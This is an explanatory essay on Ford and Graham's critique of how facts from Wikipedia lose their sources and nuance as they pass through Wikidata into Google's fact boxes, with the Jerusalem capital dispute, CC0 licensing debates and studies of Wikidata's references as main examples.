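# Heather Ford and Mark Graham on how Wikipedia facts lose their sources when machines extract them

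## How a Wikipedia article becomes data, and what Ford and Graham wrote about it

In a chapter and a paper, both from 2016, Heather Ford and Mark Graham criticized how computers handle facts from Wikipedia. They followed facts about cities from Wikipedia articles into databases and then into the panel that Google shows beside its search results. Ford is a media scholar who studies Wikipedia and its editors. She came to research from internet-rights work with groups such as Creative Commons and Privacy International. She was at the University of Leeds when the paper appeared and has since moved to the University of Technology Sydney. Graham is a geographer at the Oxford Internet Institute who works on how digital information represents places.

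In *Provenance, power and place*, Ford and Graham (2016) argue that facts lose their provenance, the record of where a statement came from, on the way from Wikipedia to search engines. A sentence in a Wikipedia article often has a footnote, other sentences around it that qualify it, and a discussion page where readers can argue with the people who wrote it. The same fact in Google's panel usually has none of these. Ford and Graham argue that this loss shifts power from ordinary users to search engines, because people who cannot trace a claim about their own city are badly placed to dispute it.

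### From article to fact box

Ford and Graham imagine a Wikipedia article about a city as about 2,000 words of prose, with headings for demographics, governance, culture and geography. In prose, editors can hedge, give dates, attribute claims and report disagreements. Many articles also have an infobox at the top right, a small table of labels and values that editors maintain. The infobox already condenses the article, and it is the part that software reads most easily.

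Bots, which are programs that edit automatically, then copy those values into a database. *Wikidata as Semantic Infrastructure* (Ford and Iliadis, 2023) describes how Wikidata, the Wikimedia movement's freely editable database of facts, got its first contents from Wikipedia's infoboxes and from the links between articles on the same subject in different languages.

In the database each fact becomes a triple, a statement in three parts. Engineers call the parts subject, predicate and object. On Wikidata they are item, property and value, as Library Carpentry's *Reference*, a glossary for librarians, sets out. The accepted manuscript of the 2016 paper has a worked example, in which Ford and Graham (2016) reduce Johannesburg to four rows:

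| Johannesburg | |
|---|---|
| Country | South Africa |
| Inception | 1886 |
| Instance of | city |
| Coordinates | 26°8'42" south, 28°3'1" east |

Each row, read together with the heading, is a triple, such as "Johannesburg – country – South Africa". Ford and Graham also use the term "key-value pair", though strictly the row is the pair and the city's name is the third part. The two names mean nothing to a computer until a label connects them, and a different label, such as "largest city in", makes a different fact from the same names. An editor can correct a population figure or add a new park without touching any other row.

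In the Slate article *Why Does Google Say Jerusalem Is the Capital of Israel?* (2015), Graham illustrated this benefit with Nairobi. An editor enters a new population figure once, and it spreads to many language versions of Wikipedia that people would otherwise have to update by hand. The Johannesburg table also shows the drawback, since none of its four rows has a source and nothing in it explains why 1886 counts as the beginning of the city.

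For this to work across databases, each name has to stand for a unique identifier. In *The Semantic Web* (2001), Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, and his colleagues Hendler and Lassila explain why with the example of a business that hires a clown service to deliver birthday balloons to its customers. The service copies the addresses from the business's database without knowing that they are billing addresses, and the clowns end up entertaining postal workers at post office boxes. Separate identifiers for "billing address" and "street address" would have prevented the mistake.

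In the last step, a search engine gathers triples from several databases, works out which thing the user means (Georgia the country or Georgia the state) and displays a selection of facts about it. Ford and Graham call this panel an infobox, but "fact box" is clearer because Wikipedia's own table is also called an infobox. Graham argued in Slate that the fact box changed what a search engine does, because it gives an answer where Google used to offer a ranked list of links and leave the reader to judge between them.

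### What a data model settles in advance

Before anyone can enter a triple, somebody has to design the data model, the rules for what kinds of things, values and relations the database can hold. In Ford and Graham's examples, a model may accept distances only in miles, accept population figures only from national statistics agencies, or restrict each country's languages to a closed list. Freebase, an early database of this type, allowed each class of thing its own set of fields, so it had to class Albert Einstein as a "musical artist" before it could list recordings of his speeches.

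Choices like these can change what an editor's action means. Ford and Iliadis retell a case from Ford's 2022 book about the Wikipedia article on *Night*, Elie Wiesel's account of the concentration camps. An editor named SarahSV had deliberately left the "genre" field in the infobox empty because scholars disagree about the genre and Holocaust deniers call the book a novel to dismiss it. A Wikidata bot had copied "autobiographical novel" from Italian Wikipedia, and the phrase then appeared in the English infobox. The software treated the deliberate blank as missing data. Wikidata lets editors mark a value as unknown or non-existent, but neither mark means that experts disagree and that a blank is the careful answer. Entering every rival genre with its source would have displayed "novel" again, which SarahSV wanted to avoid.

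Wikidata's data model is nevertheless much richer than the Johannesburg table. Teaching slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) illustrate it with the writer Douglas Adams. The item is Adams, the property is residence and the value is London. A qualifier adds an end date, and a reference reads "imported from Wikipedia". The slides also quote a design requirement that Wikibase, the software that runs Wikidata, "will not be about the truth, but about statements and their references". Under this design, the database records a statement that Adams lived in London and has a place to name whoever made it, but does not present the statement as fact.

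The remaining part of a statement is its rank, which can be preferred, normal or deprecated. Technical documentation from Wikimedia includes a sample entry for New York City, dated February 2020, in numeric codes. With names in place of the codes, three of its statements look like this:

| Property | Value | Qualifier | Rank | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Michael Bloomberg | 1 January 2002 to 31 December 2013 | normal | none |
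| Head of government | Bill de Blasio | from 1 January 2014 | preferred | none |
| Coordinates | 40.67° N, 73.94° W | none | normal | imported from English Wikipedia |

The database contains both mayors, and the rank determines which one a query returns by default. Wikidata's rules reserve the preferred rank for the most current statement, or for the statements that best represent a consensus among scientists or Wikidata's editors. People who reuse the data can therefore see only one answer when the database stores several. This is harmless for a mayor, but not for a city that two states claim as their capital. The reference column has only one entry, which names an encyclopedia but not the article within it, or the map or survey behind the figure.

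So the Johannesburg table understates what Wikidata can hold. Wikidata has a field for the source of every statement, so Ford and Graham's complaint about it must be based on how editors fill in that field and what companies do with the sources recorded there.

### How the databases feed one another

University researchers started DBpedia in 2007 to extract structured data from Wikipedia, mainly from infoboxes and categories. As late as 2014, it extracted the facts without their sources. Freebase, an openly editable database that also dates from 2007, drew heavily on Wikipedia. Google bought the company behind Freebase in 2010 and in May 2012 announced the Knowledge Graph, its own database of things and the relations between them, which supplies the fact boxes.

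Wikidata opened in October of the same year. Wikimedia Deutschland, the movement's German chapter, built most of it with €1.3 million from Google, the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Google gave a quarter of the money, according to The Signpost (2016), the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors. In December 2014 Google announced that it would close Freebase and help move its data to Wikidata. An opinion piece in The Signpost (2015) described Wikidata as Freebase's "designated successor" and said it had two purposes, housekeeping within Wikipedia and supplying data to outside users.

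Many Wikipedia infoboxes now also draw their values from Wikidata, which is how a genre label could pass from the Italian edition to the English one without any English-language editor typing it.

Much less is public about what goes into the Knowledge Graph. In *Semantic Cities*, an Oxford Internet Institute blog post about the chapter, Ford quoted Google's launch announcement, in which the company said it drew on "public sources such as Freebase, Wikipedia and the CIA World Factbook" and added to them from what people search for and what it finds on the web. Google gave these sources only as examples, and the announcement came before Wikidata existed. Ford and Graham report that Google refused to answer questions about how it arrives at its results. In 2016 the Signpost still called Wikidata a "presumed" source.

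Ford and Iliadis were more confident in 2023. They cite trade publications on search marketing, academic articles, work by Google's own researchers and Google's pages for developers. These sources make it very likely that Wikidata feeds Google's fact boxes in general, but they do not show where any particular fact came from. Outsiders can inspect the path from a Wikipedia article to the database because Wikidata logs its edits, but they have to infer the last step, from the database to the fact box, by comparing values.

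### The proofs promised in 2001

The idea behind all these databases goes back to the 2001 article in which Berners-Lee and colleagues proposed a semantic web. People would publish information as triples so that software agents could combine it and act on it. In the article's opening scene, a brother and sister use such agents to find a physiotherapist for their mother, check the insurance and rearrange everyone's appointments.

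Berners-Lee and colleagues included a way of checking sources in their proposal. In their example, an online service locates a Ms. Cook you once met and, to your surprise, places her in Johannesburg. Your computer asks the service for a "proof", and the service returns the chain of reasoning behind its answer. Your computer verifies the chain and, if you still have doubts, shows you the relevant web pages. Digital signatures would confirm that a statement really came from the source named on it. They thought software agents should not rely on any assertion until they had checked where it came from. They also wanted the system to be as decentralised as possible, and thought central control of definitions "stifling".

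Ford and Graham quote the Johannesburg passage at length. Fifteen years after that passage, one of the most prominent uses of the idea was a panel run by a single company, which often showed no source and gave readers no way to ask for a proof. Part of Ford and Graham's complaint, then, is that engineers carried out only half of the plan. That part has a technical remedy, and Wikidata's reference slot is a step towards it.

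Another part of the critique would apply even with a perfect system of proofs. Ford and Graham object to the belief that knowledge about the world can be reduced to "depoliticised data that is natural and obvious". A proof of the kind Berners-Lee and colleagues had in mind would lead the reader to the page that calls a city a capital, but it would not show that other pages deny this or who chose between them. Counting references can test the complaint about missing sources, but testing the objection to single answers requires cases in which people disagree about a place.

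### The works in order

Graham began the argument alone, and Ford has carried it on since 2016.

- April 2012: Graham, "The Problem with Wikidata", in *The Atlantic*. He warned that a shared database would leave less room for "culturally contingent representations" of places, in a passage that The Wikipedian's *The Agony and Ecstasy of Wikidata* reprints.
- 2014: Ford and Graham, "Semantic Cities", a talk at Maynooth in Ireland. The abstract, in The Programmable City's *Code and the City workshop videos*, outlines a plan to trace data about two cities through Google, Wikidata and Wikipedia.
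- November 2015: Graham's article in Slate, a short version of the argument for general readers.
- 2016: Ford and Graham, "Semantic Cities: Coded Geopolitics and the Rise of the Semantic Web", a chapter in the book *Code and the City*. Graham (2016), in *Semantic Cities*, describes its method: a comparison of how Jerusalem appears in three language editions of Wikipedia and on Wikidata, Freebase and Google.
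- 2016: Ford and Graham, "Provenance, Power and Place: Linked Data and Opaque Digital Geographies", the main theoretical statement.
- 2022: Ford, *Writing the Revolution: Wikipedia and the Survival of Facts in the Digital Age*, a book from MIT Press.
- 2023: Ford and Andrew Iliadis, "Wikidata as Semantic Infrastructure", on the classifications and the volunteer labour behind the database.

Ford still works on the question of what happens to internet users' agency when facts leave an environment that users can edit and become obscure data points in a panel. Jankowski, Ford and colleagues (2025) cite the 2016 paper for this question in *Uniting and reigniting critical Wikimedia research*.

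The journal *Environment and Planning D: Society and Space* published the 2016 paper as a commentary. Its evidence is mainly screenshots of Google's results for Oxford, taken on one day in August 2016, and a chart of how many Wikidata statements had references. The rest is argument, part of which uses the economist Amartya Sen's idea of capability to explain why the loss matters. The chapter contains the closer empirical work, which is on Jerusalem.

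## Provenance: where the source of a fact gets lost

A statement's provenance includes its source and the people and process that produced it. In their 2016 paper, Ford and Graham describe it more briefly as "source information". That phrase can mean several things, and people debating Wikidata often respond to criticism of one by defending another.

The population of Oxford in a Wikipedia article, for example, has an outside source, such as a census table, which a footnote should name. Wikipedia is an intermediary. Its editors chose that table, and its licence requires anyone who republishes the article to credit them. The article's old versions and talk page show who changed the number and what other editors said about it.

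A reader who doubts the figure needs the census table. A credit to Wikipedia warns the reader that volunteers wrote the page, but it does not supply the table. A reader who thinks the editors drew the city's boundary in the wrong place needs their discussion instead. Ford and Graham want to keep the table, the credit and the discussion, though they admit that newcomers often do not know how to use Wikipedia's tags and talk pages.

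### From the footnote to the fact box

The outside source is usually lost at the start, when a bot copies a value from an infobox into Wikidata. Max Klein, who worked on Wikidata from its early days, recalled in a 2014 interview quoted by the Signpost that people used to call it a "botpedia". The bots copied the value without its footnote and typically named only a language edition of Wikipedia as the reference, as with the coordinates of New York City. To check such a value, a reader has to find the article, work out what it contained on the day the bot read it, and hope that an editor had put a footnote there. The bots didn't copy the arguments on the article's talk page either, and Wikidata's own edit logs and talk pages begin with the bot's edit.

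Google had noticed the same weakness in Freebase. When it announced that Freebase would close, it said it could not load the contents into Wikidata as they stood. Many of the facts cited Wikipedia, and Wikidata's guidelines asked for the original source. In December 2015 Andreas Kolbe, a Wikipedia editor on the Signpost's editorial board, wrote *Whither Wikidata?*, a long Signpost opinion piece on Wikidata's sourcing. In the discussion under it, he pointed out that Wikidata's own bots were importing millions of facts that cited Wikipedia.

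Wikipedia can then lose its own credit when its facts are copied into Wikidata. Wikipedia's licence, Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike, requires anyone who republishes its text to credit it and to release the result on the same terms. Wikidata uses CC0, a public-domain dedication that lets anyone reuse the data without naming the source. A company that takes a population figure from Wikidata therefore doesn't have to credit Wikipedia, even if a bot copied the figure from there.

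Google then merges facts from several places into one panel. In 2016 its fact box for Oxford gave the city's population without a source. When Ford and Graham clicked on the word "population", they got the same number in larger type, followed by a link to the Wikipedia article on Oxford. The article's infobox had a different, more recent figure, even though the link looked like a citation. They guess that the number came from an earlier version of the article, because Google works from stored copies of web pages rather than live ones.

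Ford and Graham are specialists, yet they had to guess where the city's population figure came from. Their guess is plausible, and they could have tested part of it by searching old versions of Wikipedia's Oxford article for the number. They report no such search. Even a match would not show whether Google got the number from Wikipedia, Freebase or the same census table. Both figures may also have been correct for different years, but readers cannot tell without dates.

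Conflicting figures were a problem in Wikipedia before machines extracted them. In *Wikidata* (2014), Denny Vrandečić, who led the team that built Wikidata, and his colleague Markus Krötzsch describe three Wikipedia articles that gave different populations for Rome: the English and Italian articles on the city, and an English article called "Cities in Italy". They saw a shared database as the solution to such conflicts.

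### Circular sourcing and surviving hoaxes

Wikipedia's verifiability rule requires that readers can check a statement against a published source, and editors do not accept another Wikipedia article as that source. Kolbe argued that Wikidata's editors had abandoned this principle, since their references named Wikipedia more often than all other sources together. He worried about what editors call "citogenesis", a loop in which a false claim passes from Wikipedia through Wikidata to Google, a journalist repeats it, and a Wikipedia editor then cites the newspaper.

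Kolbe's main illustration came from *The New Yorker*. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student, edited the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as a "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up. The name later appeared in the *Independent*, the *Daily Mail* and a book from the University of Chicago, and the Wikipedia article later cited a 2010 *Telegraph* piece as evidence for it. This began four years before Wikidata opened, so the loop can happen without a database. Kolbe's claim that Wikidata would make the loop faster and wider was a prediction.

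He had firmer evidence about hoaxes. Wikipedia keeps a list of hoax articles that editors have found and deleted. Of the fifteen that had lasted longest, six still had active Wikidata entries in December 2015, about two to eleven months after deletion. One entry was for Gregory Namoff, an invented banker and minor Watergate figure. Ten months after the article was deleted, somebody added to the entry that he had died of natural causes. Only bots had ever edited the entry for another hoax, a television show called *Double Hour*.

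Kolbe went to a list of the worst cases, so six out of fifteen is not an error rate. Wikipedia had also hosted each of these hoaxes for nine or ten years, far longer than Wikidata had existed. The cases do show that a correction on Wikipedia did not automatically reach the copy in Wikidata. The entry for Namoff had lost its only source, and nothing in the database alerted anyone to this.

### How many statements need a reference?

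Ford and Graham reported in 2016 that half of Wikidata's statements had no reference and that another 30% cited only Wikipedia. Kolbe had given nearly the same figures the year before, and said that about 20% of statements had a reliable outside source.

Lydia Pintscher, Wikidata's product manager, answered him in the Signpost. She said that many statements are self-evident and that the percentage is a crude metric. She added that the share of statements with outside references had risen from 12.7% to 20.9% in a year. (She also argued that Wikidata can hold several viewpoints at once, a defence that matters most for disputed cities.)

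Wikidata's guidelines support her point about self-evident statements. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues, 2021) lists the statements that need no reference: common knowledge (the sun is a star), statements where the subject is its own source (J. K. Rowling wrote the Harry Potter books), and catalogue numbers that anyone can look up. In the Johannesburg table, "Country – South Africa" might count as common knowledge, but the founding year would not, and neither would the population of Oxford.

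Vrandečić had already tried another defence in the comments under The Signpost's *Wikidata* (2015), an enthusiastic piece about the database. He found only three references in the four opening paragraphs of the article on the anarchist Emma Goldman, which Wikipedia's editors count among their best. He wrote that much more than half of all claims on Wikipedia, and probably more than 90%, have no reference, which would make 20% a good score by comparison.

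Kolbe replied that editors use few footnotes at the top of an article because the opening summarises the body, where the sources are cited. Vrandečić had not known about this convention, so he checked the three claims he had picked out. The founding of Goldman's magazine and her prison sentence had footnotes further down, but her date of birth had none. Kolbe found the date in the book cited a couple of sentences later, one page away from the cited page, and said he would add the reference. A week later, after clicking through a couple of dozen random articles, Kolbe conceded that Vrandečić was probably right about the 90%.

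The concession helps Wikidata less than it seems to. In prose, one footnote often covers several sentences, as it did for Goldman's birthday, so a claim without its own footnote may still be easy to check. A triple loses its surrounding text as soon as software copies it elsewhere, so it needs its own reference. Charles Matthews, a volunteer on both projects, made a better case for Wikidata in the same debate. He wrote that anyone can search it for every death date that lacks a reference, whereas conflicts between the older library databases could go unnoticed.

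### The choice of CC0

In July 2012 Vrandečić wrote that a CC0 database would not be allowed to import content from a source with a licence like Wikipedia's. He added that this would not matter because Wikidata "does not plan to extract content out of Wikipedia at all". Bots were soon extracting Wikipedia content in bulk. Kolbe suspected that Google and Microsoft had made known their preference about the licence.

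Vrandečić denied this in a letter under Kolbe's piece. He wrote that he and Erik Möller, then deputy director of the Wikimedia Foundation, had each independently concluded that CC0 was the best choice, and that neither company had influenced the decision. He said he had formed his opinion before he worked for Google or Wikimedia Deutschland. His 2012 message fits this account, since he took CC0 for granted in it and joined Google only in 2013.

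He had set out his reasons in an email of May 2013, which Krötzsch (2013) quoted in full and told everybody to read. Copyright protects the way facts are expressed but not the facts themselves. The European Union also has a database right, but it covers only a collection as a whole or a large part of it. If he kept a database of British cities, he wrote, the right would not stop anyone from taking the population of Oxford from it and publishing it. He therefore thought that a licence on data meant very little, and he recommended CC0 mainly to reassure people whose lawyers would otherwise tell them to stay away.

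In the email, Vrandečić also said it often made sense to keep the record of sources even where no law requires it, because users "might want to check on their credibility". Ford and Graham agree with him that facts are generally free of copyright, and they call their own case an ethical one. So the two sides disagree less about principle than about who should preserve the sources.

Licences can still change what readers see, whether or not courts would enforce them. Kolbe noted that Microsoft's Bing search engine credited Freebase, whose licence required credit, in its fact boxes. A similar licence for Wikidata might well have led Google to show Wikidata's name under its facts, but the census, the outside source, would still have been missing.

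Bulk copying is the weak point in the legal argument for CC0. In 2018 volunteers argued about it in *Address concerns about perceived legal uncertainty of Wikidata*, a thread on Phabricator, Wikimedia's task tracker. One of them, Rspeer, objected to the wholesale import of facts, not to any single fact. Vrandečić was convinced that no breach had happened but offered to ask a lawyer, and wrote that if the lawyer disagreed, Wikidata should purge the data or change its licence. Another editor warned that a large purge would mean almost starting over. McDowell and Vetter (2024) have since renewed the criticism of CC0, and object to the way others commodify Wikidata's contents beyond what their creators intended.

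### What later studies measured

Amaral and colleagues sampled a random fifth of the items in a Wikidata snapshot from 16 April 2020. The sample contained 196 million statements, 77% of which had at least one reference. The share without any had fallen from about half to less than a quarter, so the 2016 paper's most striking number was out of date within four years. The newer count is now more than six years old.

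The figure is also an average over the whole database, and science dominates the references. More than a third of the web addresses in them led to a single site for biological data. One reference, to a catalogue of astronomical data, supported over 1.5 million statements. Amaral and colleagues did not count cities separately, so the figure for the kind of fact Ford and Graham care about could be much lower.

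References to Wikipedia made up about 5% of all distinct references in 2020. This figure isn't comparable with the 30% from 2016, which is a share of statements, because many statements can use the same reference. For example, a single reference to the Cebuano-language Wikipedia was used for more than 700,000 statements.

The same researchers tested whether references support the statements attached to them. They sampled 2,310 references, 385 in each of six languages (English, Dutch, Swedish, Spanish, Portuguese and Japanese). Where a link led to structured data, a script looked for a match. For most of the rest, five paid workers each opened the page and judged whether it contained the statement's subject, property and value, and the majority decided. In each language, about 90% of the references passed.

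That result is good, but it slightly overstates how well Wikidata is sourced, because Amaral and colleagues sampled only links that still worked, 87% of those they tried. If the 90% holds across the database, somewhat under four in five references both work and support their statement. The test also cannot detect circular sourcing. A number that a bot copied from Wikipedia will match the Wikipedia page it came from, and Wikipedia accounted for 41% of the Japanese references, 33% of the Spanish and 28% of the Portuguese.

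The researchers judged authority by the type of author and publisher of each page, and applied Wikipedia's rules on reliable sources. They found the references authoritative overall. They thought Wikidata had made a lot of progress in replacing Wikipedia references with better sources, though not yet in every language. Ordinary readers may get less from these sources than that finding suggests, because about two thirds of the links in a separate sample of 18,000 returned raw data formatted for software.

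More recent work is less favourable. Kaffee, Razniewski and Vougiouklis (2024), in *Special Issue on Wikidata Construction, Evaluation and Applications*, introduce a scoring system by Beghaeiraveri, Gray and McNeill, who rated the references in several random and topical subsets of Wikidata. The overall score was 0.58 out of 1, with strong results for accuracy and availability and weak ones for completeness and verifiability. The 2016 complaint therefore still holds for Wikidata in a milder form. Most statements now have a reference, but coverage is incomplete and readers cannot always check the references that exist.

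Kaffee and colleagues also describe ProVe, a program by Amaral, Rodrigues and Simperl that reads the page behind a reference and estimates whether the text supports the triple. It was highly accurate on a test set from Wikidata. Editors could use such a tool to find bad references far faster than by hand. It doesn't help someone reading a fact box, because a company that takes a value from Wikidata is still free to omit the reference.

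## Place: the Jerusalem study and the problem of a single answer

Ford and Graham also object that a fact box gives one answer where people disagree, a problem that better references would not solve. Their main example is Jerusalem, and they base the objection on an idea about what a place is.

Ford and Graham write that places are "informational" as well as material. Johannesburg consists of trees, buildings, concrete and sand, and also of everything people have stated about it in books, census reports, tourist leaflets and photographs. On this view, anyone who changes the information about a city changes part of the city. The abstract of *An ‘informational right to the city’?* makes the same point using Jerusalem as its example, and describes cities as "also their digital presences".

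Most of the argument needs only the weaker, more plausible claim that information about a place affects how people treat it. Ford and Graham's example is that describing Jerusalem as the capital of Israel, of Palestine or of both affects each side's claims to international support. They give no evidence that a search result has ever had this effect, and foreign ministries presumably don't base their positions on Google results. But capital status, unlike a city's coordinates, depends on what states decide, because one state declares a city its capital and others accept or reject the declaration. A company that publishes "Capital of Israel" as plain fact has therefore taken a position in the dispute over Jerusalem, even if no one at the company meant to.

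### The comparison of six platforms

For the chapter "Semantic Cities", Ford and Graham compared how Jerusalem appeared on the Arabic, Hebrew and English Wikipedias, and then on Wikidata, Freebase and Google. They read the Arabic and Hebrew articles with a translator, as Graham explained in a post for the Oxford Internet Institute.

Ford described the Google result in November 2015, in an earlier post for the Oxford Internet Institute. The fact box was titled "Jerusalem", with the words "Capital of Israel" below the title, followed by a paragraph about the city and then its area and population. Google credited the area and population to UNData, a United Nations statistics service, but gave no source for the disputed phrase "Capital of Israel".

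At that time, Ford wrote, Israel was the only country that recognised Jerusalem as Israel's capital. The State of Palestine claimed the city as its own capital. Other governments regarded it as an international city, treated Tel Aviv as Israel's capital, or took some other view. The city had no foreign embassies. The introduction to English Wikipedia's article on Jerusalem, which The Signpost quoted that December, mentioned the lack of recognition and of embassies. The fact box omitted this qualification, although one of its most likely sources included it.

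Some of these diplomatic facts have changed. In December 2017 President Trump recognised Jerusalem as Israel's capital, and the American embassy moved there in May 2018. PolGeoNow (2017), a website about disputed territories, reviewed other governments' positions days after the announcement. Vanuatu had reportedly recognised the city earlier that year. Czechia recognised only West Jerusalem, and Russia linked its position on West Jerusalem to a Palestinian capital in the east.

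Ford and Graham also read the talk pages on Wikidata, where editors disputed the facts and accused one another of pushing a point of view. Kolbe wrote in the Signpost that almost nobody who read Google's panel would know about these arguments.

Ford names four effects of moving facts out of Wikipedia in this way:

- The data loses nuance.
- Readers can no longer easily see where it came from.
- Users have less power to contest it.
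- Personalised results stop users from seeing how their information differs from other people's.

The Jerusalem case is good evidence for the loss of nuance but poor evidence for the effect of personalisation. Graham reported in Slate that searches from Britain, the United States, Israel and the Palestinian Territories all produced "capital of Israel". Part of the problem was that Palestinians got the same answer as everyone else.

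### Why Google gave one answer

Writing in Slate, Graham thought it "far more likely" that the label came from databases and the algorithms that govern them than from somebody at Google making a political point. Google handles so many searches, he reasoned, that it tends not to override results by hand. He could not confirm where the label came from because Google did not disclose its sources.

Ford's post goes further and describes the chapter as tracing Google's label "to its origins in Wikipedia". A comparison of platforms can't establish that, because if two have the same wording, either may have copied the other, or both may have used a third source. The *CIA World Factbook*, which Google had also named as a source, is another possible origin.

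Graham's other cases, from searches he ran in London, give the database explanation some indirect support. The country counts are his and date from November 2015.

| Search | Google's result | What the result left out |
|---|---|---|
| Londonderry | corrected to "Derry" | Unionists in Northern Ireland use the first name and Irish nationalists the second |
| Abu Musa | an Iranian island in the Persian Gulf | In an Arab view, it belongs to the United Arab Emirates and lies in the Arabian Gulf |
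| Taipei | the capital of Taiwan | Only 21 UN members recognised Taiwan |
| Northern Cyprus | a state | Only one other country recognised it |
| Kosovo | a territory | 112 other countries recognised it |

Google called Northern Cyprus a state and Kosovo a territory, which looks more like the result of separate sources and rules that nobody had compared than of a consistent political line. Those sources weren't necessarily Wikipedia or Wikidata. The Derry case may not involve a database of facts, because Google changed the search term there, perhaps based on what other people type.

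The two explanations also overlap. Somebody at Google decided that a fact box would have one short line describing a city. That decision made a single answer very likely for Jerusalem, even if the box's designers never thought about Jerusalem.

Printed maps have the same difficulty. On a Canterbury Christ Church University blog, a former editor of the *Cartographic Journal* recalls a row in 2003, when the Islamic Human Rights Commission, a British group, demanded an apology because an atlas from a leading British publisher had labelled Jerusalem the "national capital" of Israel. A map label, like a line in a fact box, has little room to explain a dispute. Linked data did not create this problem, but it allows one choice to appear in many products at once. *Wikidata's Worldview* (Iliadis and Gonzalez, 2025) names Google's Knowledge Graph and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa among the products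 that Wikidata supplies.

### Several values for one property

Wikidata's makers and editors reply that a property can have more than one value, so editors can list Jerusalem as the capital of both Israel and Palestine and attach a source to each claim. In her 2020 essay *Wikipedia's not so little sister is finding its own way*, Pintscher wrote that Wikidata collects different points of view together with their sources and context. An entry can record which official body supports or disputes a territorial claim. In her view, technology that hides such conflicts takes away people's ability to understand and resolve them.

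GerardM (2015), a Wikidata editor, was blunter when Kolbe posted the Slate article to a Wikimedia mailing list. He wrote that Wikidata had ways to include more than one truth and that, because it was a wiki, anyone who found a problem should deal with it. He was more worried that half of Wikidata's items had fewer than three statements.

The reply describes Wikidata correctly. Graham had written that multiple truths are "hard to fold into a single database entry", and the software makes this easier than he suggested. But someone who searches on Google doesn't see the Wikidata entry. A query may return only the preferred value, as with New York's two mayors, and a company can then drop further values. Wikidata may therefore store both claims while the reader sees only one.

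The reply also applies only to statements. Wikidata items have a short description in each language too, with no place for a second version or a reference. "Capital of Israel" is the kind of phrase editors write there. Nobody outside Google knows whether the 2015 label came from a description, but if it did, being able to add a second value to a statement would have made no difference.

In his letter under Kolbe's article, Vrandečić called Graham's message important and said he had told him so repeatedly. He regretted that readers' comments about an "unfortunate choice of example" had drowned it out. Graham's own account supports this. The day after the article appeared, Graham (2015) reported in *The move from a human-readable to a machine-readable web* that pro-Israeli activists had bombarded the article, his Twitter account and his email. He answered that he was not arguing for either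 side, and that his critics were behaving like the databases he had criticised by refusing to accept that several positions exist. Vrandečić did not dispute that Google showed a single answer.

### When people disagree about the thing itself

Adding values works best when everyone agrees on what the item is and disagrees only about one of its properties. The software researcher Dirk Riehle raised a harder case after a Wikidata session at Wikimania, the Wikimedia movement's annual conference. In *World views are not data inconsistencies* (2013), he argued that a reference database needs a model of the world, and that people will sometimes never agree on one. The session's speakers had said that properties with several values handle such disagreements.

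Daniel Kinzler, one of Wikidata's developers, assured Riehle that the database could handle different world views well. Vrandečić commented that Wikidata "only contains simple data, not world views". That comment is hard to reconcile with Pintscher's later essay, in which she wrote that "conflicting worldviews need to be surfaced". Riehle accepted that editors could model some disagreements, but he still did not see how Wikidata could keep rival views apart where they conflict and join them where they share data. He expected this to become much harder once people disagreed about the model itself.

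Tibet is one example. English Wikipedia has separate articles for Tibet, the geographic region, and the Tibet Autonomous Region, the political unit within China. Other language editions draw the distinction differently. A Wikidata link between articles in different languages means that both are about the same thing, so editors have to decide which Tibet an article describes before anyone can enter a population or a border. Adding values to an item does not settle the disagreement, which is about which items should exist. Editors could create another item for a third idea of Tibet, but this would separate articles that readers might expect to find linked.

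Jerusalem has the same difficulty. Czechia's position in 2017 was that West Jerusalem is Israel's capital, so an editor who listed Czechia as a supporter of "Jerusalem – capital of – Israel" would misreport that position. An accurate entry would need a separate item for West Jerusalem, or a qualifier that limits the claim to part of the city.

The population figure in Google's fact box depends on the same boundary. Israel annexed East Jerusalem after the 1967 war, and the city's population is much smaller without it. Readers could see from the UNData credit who published the number, but not that governments disagree about where the city ends. Lost sources and lost nuance are therefore separate problems. A well-sourced figure can hide a dispute that a paragraph without footnotes could describe fairly.

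A source could even have made things worse for *Night*, whose genre SarahSV had deliberately left blank. Citing a scholar who calls the book a novel would have satisfied Wikidata's rules and given authority to the label she was trying to keep out. She also had trouble finding out when the label was added, because it appeared in old versions of the English article too.

### One database for many languages

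In his April 2012 *Atlantic* article, Graham based his warning about a shared database on differences between Wikipedia's language editions, where each community of editors had settled on its own account of a subject. One of his examples was that the Estonian and Russian editions describe the Bronze Soldier, a Soviet war memorial in Tallinn, in noticeably different ways. The Arabic and Hebrew articles on Hezbollah differ even more.

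Each language edition still has its own articles, since Wikidata supplies data to Wikipedia and does not replace its prose. Ford and Graham acknowledge that each edition can choose which of an item's data to use. The problem of a single answer arises in the shared entry, where they report that editors from different language projects still clash. It also arises when companies take data from Wikidata without looking at the articles.

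In 2016 Ford and Graham reported a related criticism from Wikipedia editors, that people can discuss Wikidata's entries only in English. Ford has repeated the claim in later work, citing Graham's *Atlantic* article. But Graham wrote that article six months before Wikidata opened, so he could only predict how editors would talk to one another. Taken literally, the claim is wrong. Editors can write in any language on a talk page, and Wikidata has general discussion forums in French, German, Spanish and other languages.

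A milder version is more plausible. Each item has one talk page for editors from every edition of Wikipedia. If a Hebrew speaker and an Arabic speaker disagree there about Jerusalem, they need a common language, and it will often be English. Items have labels, descriptions and alternative names in 358 languages, according to *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023), but these help people read an entry more than argue about it. Wikidata also identifies each concept by a number instead of an English name, so that "human" is Q5, but Pintscher concedes that this "does not eliminate the language issue".

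### Disputed places in 2026

The single-answer problem also affects tests of language models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested models on factual questions, using Wikidata as the answer key. Its audit found a group of questions for which "Wikidata picks one answer" and a reasonable model may give another. The key placed Loaita Cay, one of the Spratly Islands, in Vietnam, although China and the Philippines also claim it. It listed Cape Plaka, in Crimea, as part of Ukraine, which is most countries' legal position, although Russia has controlled the area since 2014.

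For disputed places, the researchers either dropped the question, as they did for Loaita Cay, or accepted Wikidata's choice. For organisations with several founders, they gave credit for any correct name. Their grading system could therefore accept more than one answer, but they did not use this for sovereignty. Sovereignty is different because three states that each claim to own an island cannot all be right. Even so, a model that named the Philippines as a claimant of Loaita Cay would have been correct.

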